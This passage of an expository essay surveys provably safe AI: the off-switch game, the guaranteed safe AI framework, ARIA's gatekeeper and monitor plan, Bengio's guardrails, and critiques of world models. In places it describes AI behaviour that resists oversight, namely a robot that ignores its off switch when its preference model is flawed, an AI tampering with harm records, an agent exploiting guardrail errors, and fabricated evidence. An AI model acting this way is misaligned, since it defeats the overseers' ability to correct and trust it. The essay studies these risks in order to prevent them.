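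The second challenge is the specification. They recommended specifying the behaviour of the whole system first and working back to the learned component. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second takes half a second to react, then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It travels 10 metres before braking and another 25 before stopping. If the car must never hit a stationary obstacle, its vision network must recognise every such obstacle by the time it is 35 metres away. Mistakes about more distant objects don't violate this requirement. This approach avoids having to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but it still requires a model of how pedestrians look to a camera.

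The third challenge is to model the learned component, which may have millions of weights and may keep changing after verification. The remaining challenges are to make the computations scale and to build systems that are correct by construction, rather than having to fix a finished design during verification. Powell in 2009 and Melo and colleagues in 2025 gave similar advice about construction.

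By 2022, tools existed for parts of this programme. One was Scenic, a language for describing random traffic scenes. It lets a tool search for failures by varying positions, colours and weather in plausible ways instead of changing pixels arbitrarily. Such a search can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. The paper set out an agenda, and for the hardest items, the environment and the specification, it offered principles rather than theorems.

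### Russell's provably beneficial AI

Someone has to supply the specification Φ in Seshia's formula. Russell, also at Berkeley, thought it was a mistake to give a powerful machine a fixed objective, because people would leave something out. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. He called this "provably beneficial" AI. The idea resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal that an AI should treat its programmers' statements as evidence about the right goal, but Russell and his students proved theorems about it.

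In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues considered a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Let U be the value of the action to the person, which the robot does not know. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, then

> E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the robot's expected payoff from waiting, and the right side is its expected payoff from the better of acting and switching off. On average, then, the robot never loses by leaving the off switch to the person, and it strictly gains if it thinks U could be positive or negative.

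Russell's book illustrates this with a robot about to book a hotel. The robot estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to its user, with all values equally likely. Acting at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that the user approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), treats the person and the robot as partners in a game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. In a version from Russell's book, a woman values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Working alone, she would make two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5. With the robot watching,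 making two paperclips leads to a total value of 92θ and making one of each leads to 51, so she makes two paperclips only if θ is above about 0.554. By making one of each, she teaches the robot that she has little preference between them.

"Provably" means something different here than it does for seL4. The theorems describe ideal agents that calculate expected values perfectly in a game whose rules everyone knows. They are not about any particular program. To apply them to a real system, someone would also have to show that the program approximates the ideal agent, that it considers the person's true preferences possible, and that it interprets the person's behaviour correctly.

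The result about the off switch depends heavily on these conditions. If the user in the hotel example makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, whatever the stakes, asking is worth 18 − 26e. Once e exceeds about 31%, the robot expects to do better by going ahead without asking. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey showed that a programming error in the robot's set of possible preferences can have the same effect. A robot that wrongly rules out every preference by which its plan would be harmful sees no benefit in letting anyone stop it. Yudkowsky raised a related problem he called fully updated deference. The robot defers because it expects to learn something from the person, so it has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. This does no harm if it has learned the right preferences, but if its method of learning was faulty, people would most need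 the off switch when the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will let them use it.

Russell's theorems are thus only about an AI's goals, while those from seL4 and Reluplex are only about code and neural networks. Russell, Seshia and Reluplex co-developer Clark Barrett later worked together on the 2024 framework that gave guaranteed safe AI its name.

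## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

Eight months before that framework appeared, two of its seventeen authors, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof was the only way to keep control of machines smarter than people. They thought training AI to behave well would never be enough, because anyone can take an open model and use it for harm. They wanted designs that would stay safe even against an AI looking for a way to break them. An AI cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, they wrote, however intelligent it becomes.

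### Why proof was "the only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro's main argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems), which states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They concluded that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail. A powerful AI might find that way, and would use it if it were malicious.

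This is correct for a finite computer with a known program, because either some run violates the property or a list of all the runs proves that none does. But the list may be far too long to write down, as it was for Powell's kilobyte of memory, so a system can be safe even if nobody ever has a proof. The argument is weaker for physical objects. If the axioms don't imply that a lock stays shut, it opens in some world that fits the axioms, but that world need not be ours.

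Another of their arguments does not depend on the theorem. Without a proof, people must rely on evidence, which a hostile AI can fabricate. This is a good reason to ask for a proof whenever one is possible. It supports the claim in the paper's abstract that proof is the only path that *guarantees* control. It gives less support to the title's claim that proof is the only path to control, because an AI could turn out to be controllable without any guarantee.

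### Code and hardware that carry proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI systems to consist of proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. "Provably compliant" hardware would run only programs with such a proof. A "provable contract" would similarly restrict a physical device, using secure hardware to check a formal rule before the device acts.

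In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA, and spread it with drones. Provable contracts could stop them at several points. The design program would output a molecule only with a proof that it is safe for people, the DNA synthesiser would also need a proof to run, and the drones would not take off.

They expected the deployed code to be an ordinary program, because neural networks seemed too messy to verify. A network would do the learning, and another AI would then work out what it had learned and rewrite it as a program with a proof. They expected the program to perform as well as the network, reasoning that networks are powerful because of how they learn rather than how they run. The plan assumes that a program simple enough to verify can hold what a large network knows. They also worried that an AI might already have to be an AGI to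 turn all its own knowledge into code, and that by then it could be too late.

An AI would write both the code and the proof, and nobody would have to trust the AI because a simple program could check the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed out that a checker for Metamath, a system for formal proofs, takes only 300 lines of code. Finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but splitting the proof into shorter ones greatly reduces that number. If each symbol doubles the number of candidates, a proof of 40 symbols has about a trillion, while two separate proofs of 20 symbols have about two million in total. AI was already getting better at finding proofs. In 2020 a system from OpenAI proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems, and in 2022 one from Meta proved 82.6%.

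People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them make it complete. Tegmark and Omohundro left requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" for later and suggested starting with easier ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. One open problem they listed was how to prove that the probabilities of bad outcomes are below a specified limit. The 2024 framework made this kind of proof its main goal.

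### The three components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) brought together several research plans that had developed separately. David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). At the UK government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, he, Tegmark, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had discovered how similar their plans were.

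A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces or checks evidence that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

For an AI that designs DNA sequences, the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification would forbid sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from a given sequence is below a set limit.

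In simplified notation, let π be the AI's policy, which determines how it acts given what it has observed. The guarantee then has this form:

> For every probability distribution P that the world model allows, P(π violates the specification) ≤ δ.

δ is the risk that people are willing to accept, and Dalrymple and colleagues wanted it to be set through public deliberation. Other industries already work with figures like this. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theoretical understanding brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

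"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the ways to build the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Each component has its own scale, so entries in the same row of this table do not correspond to each other.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Judgements of a pool of people | Improvised tests |
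| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Handwritten, for limited properties | Random tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks linking concepts to physical states | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
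| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
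| 9 | | | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof that people can read |

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A formal proof does not have to reach level 10, because people only need to understand the checker. But their definition allows methods whose estimates become correct only with unlimited computing time. Such a method may work well, but when it stops, nobody knows how far its estimate is from the truth.

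The specification may need a definition of harm. They considered one that counts an action as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a hospital robot blocks a corridor and delays a nurse. Whether it caused harm depends on how much delay counts as normal, and on whether the nurse would have been quicker if the robot had gone another way. People have to choose the default, and the world model has to predict what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. They described applying the definition to a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

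### What the guarantee does with uncertainty

A world model can represent uncertainty in two ways. It can assign probabilities to the possibilities, such as a 30% chance of rain, which is Bayesian uncertainty. It can also list the possibilities without assigning them probabilities, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. In the Knightian case the guarantee must hold for every possibility on the list, which is why the formula above begins with "for every probability distribution".

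A world model can include people without predicting exactly what they will do. Nobody can accurately model a pedestrian's mind, but the model can allow the pedestrian to do anything physically possible up to a certain speed. The verifier must then show that a car is safe whatever the pedestrian does. If the model allows too much, the verifier won't be able to show that any car is safe.

The model itself may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues gave a simple example in which the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps. If a policy provably meets its specification according to the model, it meets it in reality with a probability of at least

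> (1 − ε)ⁿ

This is the formula for goals that survive n risky self-modifications, so the guarantee weakens with every step in the same way.

### A certificate for a robot near an edge

Proving a bound on a probability can take only a few lines. For example, suppose a robot starts four steps from the edge of a quay, with no limit on how far away it can go. With each move, it gets one step farther from the edge with probability 10/11 or slips one step closer with probability 1/11. The specification is that it never reaches the edge.

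The proof uses a function B, which gives each state a number that measures danger. If the robot is x steps from the edge, let

> B(x) = 1/10ˣ

B has four properties:

1. It is never negative.
2. It is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The only unsafe state is the edge, where x is 0 and B is 1.
3. It starts at 0.0001, because x is 4.
4. From any safe state, it does not rise in expectation. A step away from the edge divides B by 10 and a step towards it multiplies B by 10, so the expected value after a move is (10/11) × B/10 + (1/11) × 10B, which equals B.

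The robot therefore has at most a 0.0001 chance of ever reaching the edge. Suppose it makes up to n moves, stopping if it reaches the edge. By properties 3 and 4, the average value of B over all possible runs is still at most 0.0001. Let p be the probability that the robot reaches the edge within those n moves. The runs that reach the edge contribute at least p × 1 to the average, and the others contribute at least 0, so p is at most 0.0001. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds for the chance of ever reaching the edge.

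A function with these properties is a certificate. (Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises in expectation a supermartingale.) The invariant in the proof about Euclid's program is a special case, where B is 0 in every state that satisfies the invariant and 1 in every other state. B starts at 0 and stays there, so the probability of failure is 0.

An untrusted AI can find B. For a complicated system, the search may be very hard, and B may itself be a neural network. The AI must also supply a proof of the four properties. The last is usually the hardest to prove because it concerns every safe state. The proof checker only has to check the AI's proof. People have to make sure that the world model is accurate and that the list of unsafe states is complete.

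Tests could support the same figure, but 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.0001 would require about 30,000 runs without a failure. Each run would have to last as long as real use and take place in the same conditions.

The certificate also works if nobody knows the exact chance of slipping, as long as it is never more than 1/11, because a smaller chance only makes B fall. One proof therefore covers a whole set of world models, as Knightian uncertainty requires. But if the quay is wet and the real chance is 1/5, the robot reaches the edge with probability 1/256, about 39 times the proven limit, even though a checker would find no error in the proof.

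Even a small chance of such a mistake can matter more than the certified risk. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each move. Over 1,000 moves, the chance of at least one error is about 0.001, ten times the risk in the certificate. Critics doubt that anyone can model the physical world, let alone people, that accurately.

### The gatekeeper plan

ARIA, which funds ambitious research, had already begun to turn these ideas into a programme. Its funding call, *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*, invited researchers to develop the mathematics for world models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the plan, first published in February 2024 and later revised. At its centre was a "gatekeeper", which would use powerful AI to keep another AI within agreed limits. The work would go as follows:

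1. Human experts and AI assistants build a world model of, say, an electricity grid. The experts audit it and write the specification.
2. Developers adapt a powerful AI model into a controller for the grid, and train it to be easy to verify as well as effective.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model, and a formally verified checker confirms the proof.
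4. The people affected decide whether the proven level of risk is acceptable.
5. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model. If verification of the controller fails, a backup takes over that performs less well but has stronger guarantees.

The last step resembles the geofence on the HACMS helicopter, which could override unverified software. Some systems would also verify decisions while running. This can be much easier than verifying a controller in advance, because the verifier only has to consider the current situation, not every situation that might arise.

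One example specification limited the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The AI would not be to blame for accidents that would have happened anyway, but it would also have no duty to prevent them unless another part of the specification required it.

Dalrymple expected three objections and intended each part of the programme to disprove one of them. Sceptics might say that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI trained to meet such a specification could not compete, or that no one would use it even if it were competitive. He hoped to answer them with a working system in at least one narrow field, such as electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

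The revised plan accepted weaker evidence than the original. It allowed estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided that the method includes adversarial training. Such estimates correspond to levels 7 to 9 on the verifier scale. Dalrymple was not sure that AI could find enough proofs, so the programme would explore both proofs and estimates.

### How proofs were meant to bring agreement

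The plan was also meant to change how governments and companies thought about the race to build powerful AI. They could agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and use those systems to strengthen society's defences against rogue AI. Once the defences were good enough, it would be safe to release more powerful agents. Dalrymple argued that whether such an agreement was rational depended on how many years the work would take and how much of unconstrained AI's economic value the verified systems could provide in the meantime.

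He estimated that people expected it to take 30 years and yield 3% of the value. With those expectations, nobody would want to cooperate. A successful programme might change the expectations to 13 years and 6%, and he thought the true figures could be 10 years and 20%. In his model, that change in expectations would turn the race into a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the others to cooperate.

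But a stag hunt has another stable outcome, in which everyone races because they expect everyone else to. The participants therefore need a reason to trust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues saw an advantage in proofs because rivals can check a certificate without trusting whoever produced it, much as countries inspect each other's nuclear activities under a treaty.

This comparison holds only partly, because nuclear inspectors also look for undeclared facilities. A certificate can show that one AI system meets an agreed specification, but not whether its owner is secretly running another system without one. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would solve this problem if every maker of advanced chips adopted it, but that itself requires an agreement. ARIA later changed course after judging that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely, as *Safeguarded AI programme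 thesis v2* explains.

### Bengio's cautious committee

The robot's certificate relied on a world model that someone had supplied. Bengio wanted a bound on harm for an AI that has to learn its world model from data and cannot be sure which theory is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. If they vote, the majority may overrule the member who is right. If they always follow whoever predicts the most harm, they will never underestimate the danger, but one implausible theory can block every action. The paper proposes following the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

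The method starts by giving each theory a prior probability and updating it as data arrives, which yields the posterior probability. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Suppose an AI is considering some action and has three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
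|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is about 0.9%. If α is 5%, only A and B are plausible, and the bound on harm is 2%. If α is 0.5%, C is plausible too, and the bound is 60%. A guardrail that allows risks of up to 5% would permit the action in the first case and block it in the second.

The theorem shows how small α has to be:

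> If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the robot's certificate. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, so α must be below 0.0005. Let B be 0.0005 divided by the true theory's current posterior. B starts at 0.0005/0.01 = 0.05 and reaches 1 only if the posterior falls to 0.0005. B is never negative, and its expected value does not rise when the data come from the true theory, so the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most 5%. If it never does, the true theory stays on the list of plausible theories, so the most pessimistic theory on the list predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

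The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list. If that theory's prior is tiny, α must be tiny too, and almost any single theory is then enough to block an action.

Bengio and colleagues saw this problem in an experiment. A simulated agent chose among ten options with unknown rewards for up to 25 rounds, and died if a reward exceeded a threshold. It had 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the hypotheses' predictions.

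Risk can also accumulate over an episode when only the risk of each action is limited. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of dying.

An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to write a formal definition of harm, although the AI needs data containing information about harm. An AI might then tamper with the records to make it appear that no harm happened. Until the first successful tampering, the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well, so a sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps considering both. If tampering itself counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

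The calculation is far too large to do exactly for a realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggested training neural networks to approximate it, but the approximation could be wrong, and an agent that proposes actions might learn to find those the guardrail evaluates incorrectly.

### What LawZero had produced by late 2026

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues) presented the project's main theoretical result, a formal argument that training a Scientist AI would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

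The core of the design is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, developers would convert most text into records of who claimed what. The Predictor treats "Author A wrote that X" as a fact to explain, and the truth of X is one possible explanation. This is meant to stop it from imitating people and their goals. The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Separate code takes any actions, and a guardrail uses the Predictor's estimates of harm to withhold dangerous outputs.

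The theorem concerns the outcome of training. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the odds of a specified harmful event by more than a set amount. The argument groups all possible Predictors by how well they score in training, and then states:

> P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

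Bengio and colleagues did not calculate R or C for a real system. They argued that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which random Predictors almost never make, and that C is small because the training never rewards harmful consequences. A sceptic would dispute these claims, and the theorem assumes a limit on C instead of proving one. Training could favour some ability that makes a Predictor both more accurate and more dangerous, even if nobody rewards the danger.

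One of their examples shows both the value and the limits of consequence-invariance. A Predictor forecasts whether a point on a line will move left or right, and its forecasts influence the movement. If left and right are otherwise equivalent, a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them as mirror images, so it cannot steer the point to 5 from both sides, but it could still steer the point to 0, which is its own mirror image.

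The argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build around it. It also judges safety by the best conclusion one could draw from the training data, and that conclusion may miss a danger. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) called the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

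LawZero had less to show in working systems. It published a non-technical overview of its design and an experiment in which existing language models could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activity. In July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core parts of the Scientist AI. LawZero's immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. It was still building the Scientist AI in November.

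### From the programme of 2005

Yudkowsky's 2005 definition of Friendliness already contained much of the later framework. He wanted a machine to verify an AI's code against a formal model, accepted that the proof would depend on assumptions, and treated translating human intentions into a specification as a separate problem. Dalrymple and colleagues kept all of this and, like Yudkowsky, expected AI to do much of the proving.

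"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" dropped the requirement that an AI prove its goals will survive every change it makes to itself. The framework applies regardless of how the AI was built or what its goals are, as long as the verifier can establish that its behaviour or outputs meet the specification. The Löbian obstacle does not arise, because a verifier outside the AI's control checks every new version. The specification can also be much narrower. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition aimed at everything people would want, which is the top of the specification scale. The specification for an electricity grid's gatekeeper needs to cover only the harm that a grid controller can do.

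The goal changed from near-certainty to probability because the theorems were about different things. In 2004 Yudkowsky hoped for near-certainty, but he limited proof to things an AI can control almost perfectly, such as its own transistors. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted theorems about injuries, diseases and power cuts. Those depend on chance, on people and on facts that nobody has measured, so proving that their probability is zero would require a world model that few people would believe.

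*On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeated Goertzel's objection that physicists may revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues replied that today's theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the AI to stay within those limits. They acknowledged that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on the details of human cells.

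Dalrymple and colleagues suggested approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before each new one, because short periods are easier to verify. But if the guarantee for each period allows a small risk, the risks accumulate. Yudkowsky had wanted proof to remove this same danger from repeated self-modification. The robot's certificate avoids this accumulation because it limits the chance of ever reaching the edge, but it holds only if the world model stays accurate for as long as the robot keeps moving.

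## Can the physical world be modelled well enough for a proof?

The certificate for the robot on the quay holds only if the world model gives the right chance of slipping. In 2004, Yudkowsky confined proof to things like an AI's own transistors because of worries about this kind of modelling error, and Goertzel raised the problem again in 2010. It became the main objection to provably safe AI once Tegmark and Omohundro, and then Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed theorems about viruses, drones and power grids.

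In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson gave five reasons why strong guarantees about AI in the physical world would not come soon. Omohundro replied in the comments. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, answered Dickson and another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

### A Mars landing, a bridge and a spring

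Dickson's first objection was that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world is not a system of symbols. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, it relied on a computer. Engineers had exhaustively checked the computer's design with a formal tool, which ruled out bugs in the design but not a short circuit or a bad descent. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cited an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%. He added that proving a drone cannot crash would be so valuable that someone would have done it by now if it were practical.

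Omohundro pointed to the world's five million bridges, which rarely collapse because engineers follow tested rules and know where the rules apply. An AI could design a bridge and attach a machine-checked proof that the design follows those rules, but the proof would not show that the bridge will stand. Another commenter noted that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that a designer who wanted a collapse could look for a bridge that obeys every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not withstand a powerful adversary. He wanted better rules, with proofs that cover everything a given class of attackers could do.

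Such a proof needs a model that includes the lowest level an attacker can reach. Omohundro's example was Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads the same cells of a memory chip until bits flip in neighbouring cells. A proof that treats memory as ones and zeros does not rule this out, because the attack works through the chip's electrical behaviour. For self-driving cars, Omohundro wanted manufacturers to supply certificates for every level of the system, but accepted that the AI and its social surroundings were harder to model than the chips and the operating system. His reply limits the claim to physical systems that engineers already model well, and does not answer Dickson's objection for other systems.

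In a December 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that harm should be impossible according to the laws of physics, because no adversary can break those laws, however intelligent it is. Omohundro argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everything in ordinary life. Several commenters doubted that this helps much, since nobody can use the equations for particles to work out how water freezes under pressure.

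Omohundro had a better answer, which was that a proof does not have to simulate anything. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v, obeys

> m × (rate of change of v) = −k × x

The energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² therefore never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k) in either direction. This limit holds as long as the equation does, and nobody has to calculate where the weight will be at any moment. The energy is an invariant, like the common divisor in Euclid's program. This answers the objection that a physical guarantee requires a complete simulation, at least for systems simple enough to have a useful invariant. A commenter thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find a useful invariant for a large neural network. Omohundro agreed that such systems are hard to predict, but thought people could still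 confine them within proven limits.

### Viruses, cells and missing data

Dickson also argued that the most worrying threats are too complex to model and that people lack the initial data such a model would need. His main example was the 2024 framework's check on DNA sequences. He thought predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. As for data, researchers at Google had mapped a cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would fill more than a billion one-terabyte disks.

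Hatfield-Dodds criticised the same example in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists do not know what much of the genetic material already in people does.

Ammann replied that a model can be right without being exact. Formal-methods researchers call a model a sound overapproximation if it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot, like the one that lets a pedestrian do anything up to a certain speed. For a virus, she proposed asking only whether it can enter a human cell. One would model how each protein that the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, on a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. The test would also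 reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

This removes the need for the whole-body simulation and for most of the missing data. The test still requires a complete list of surface proteins, including rare variants, and a calculation that never misses a dangerous pair. Ammann acknowledged that the system she wanted to build around it was beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had mentioned that someone might use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a cell, and a virus that cannot enter human cells might still destroy crops.

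Omohundro gave up more of the original claim. He wrote that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic way to tell which sequences are safe, although their 2023 paper had described a design program that outputs only molecules proven safe for people. Instead, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that nobody can make the synthesiser produce anything else. The board's experts would judge the biology, so the proof would only have to cover the machine. That is much more feasible, and it would stop someone from ordering smallpox, but it would not help the board decide about a sequence that nobody has studied.

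### How an error in the model grows

Another commenter, Agustin Martinez Suñe, objected that the framework asks for a limit on the probability of failure, not the failure rate of 0% that Dickson had described. Martinez Suñe was right about the 2024 paper, but Dickson answered that the limit would have to be very close to zero anyway, because even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is too high. How accurate must a world model be to support such a small limit?

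Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the true probabilities are within a distance d of the model's. Imagine running the model and reality side by side from the same starting point, with their chance events matched as closely as possible:

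1. At each step the two can be made to agree with probability at least 1 − d.
2. They therefore agree for all of H steps with probability at least (1 − d)ᴴ.
3. So they come apart at some point with probability at most 1 − (1 − d)ᴴ, which is never more than H × d.
4. If the system fails in reality, then either it also fails in the model or the two have come apart.

This gives

> true risk over H steps ≤ proved risk + H × d

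Suppose someone has proved a risk of at most 0.0001, the model is off by at most 0.0001 at each step, and the system runs for 1,000 steps. The proof then guarantees only that the true risk is at most 0.0001 + 1,000 × 0.0001, or about 0.1.

Researchers in reinforcement learning use a similar result, the simulation lemma, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) traces to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. The usual version is too pessimistic about how errors add up, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) points out that it soon counts more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. In the example, H × d reaches 2 after 20,000 steps, though a probability cannot exceed 1, while the formula in step 3 gives 86%. After 1,000 steps, H × d gives 10% and the formula gives 9.5%, so the correction helps little.

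This is also true of the robot on the quay, although some errors barely affect its risk. If its chance of slipping is 0.0001 higher than the model states, its risk of ever reaching the edge rises only from 0.0001 to about 0.0001005. But if the slipping chance is right and the model has left out the wind, which on each move has a 0.0001 chance of blowing the robot into the water from wherever it stands, the distance d is the same and the robot has a 9.5% chance of going into the water within 1,000 moves. Someone who knows only that the model is within 0.0001 of the truth has to allow for the wind.

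### Measurement, caution and monitoring

More proof does not help, because it reduces only the first term. If someone proved that the robot never fails in the model, the limit would still be about 0.1. Better measurement reduces d. If d is one in ten million, the limit falls to 0.0002. Showing with 95% confidence that a gust is no more likely than that requires about 30 million moves without one, in the same conditions as real use. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly argues that simulators learned from data must be improved by changing how they learn, not by analysing the gap between simulator and reality more tightly.

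Ammann's cautious models offer another way to reduce d, which then has to cover only what the model leaves out. Setting a high enough upper limit on the chance of slipping accounts for the slippery quay, but the model accounts for wind only if someone thinks to include it. A model that allowed gusts of any strength at any time would be sound but too strict for any robot to pass.

Restricting the design also helps. The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula* weights the model's error at each state by how often the system visits that state, so errors at states it never visits do not matter. For example, a robot that stays indoors does not need a model of the wind. This supports Omohundro's advice to design systems so that they can be verified, instead of trying to verify whatever has been built.

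A monitor with a backup controller, as in ARIA's plan, can catch some of the remaining errors. In one arrangement that Ammann described, the verifier proves only that for the next couple of steps the backup could still recover, and does not have to prove that the main controller is safe. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but thought it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This overlooks that the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor can check. A monitor would notice a quay slowly getting wetter, but the first gust would put the robot in the water before any backup could act.

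Useful models often have no known d. Ammann's example was a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, but three imaginary springs described it well enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody had proved a limit on the springs' error. That hardly matters for table tennis, but a safety certificate based on such a model would have an unknown second term. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris et al., 2026) surveys work on learning and verifying robot controllers and lists remaining obstacles to making realistic robots safer this way.

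### Cheap proofs and verified tools

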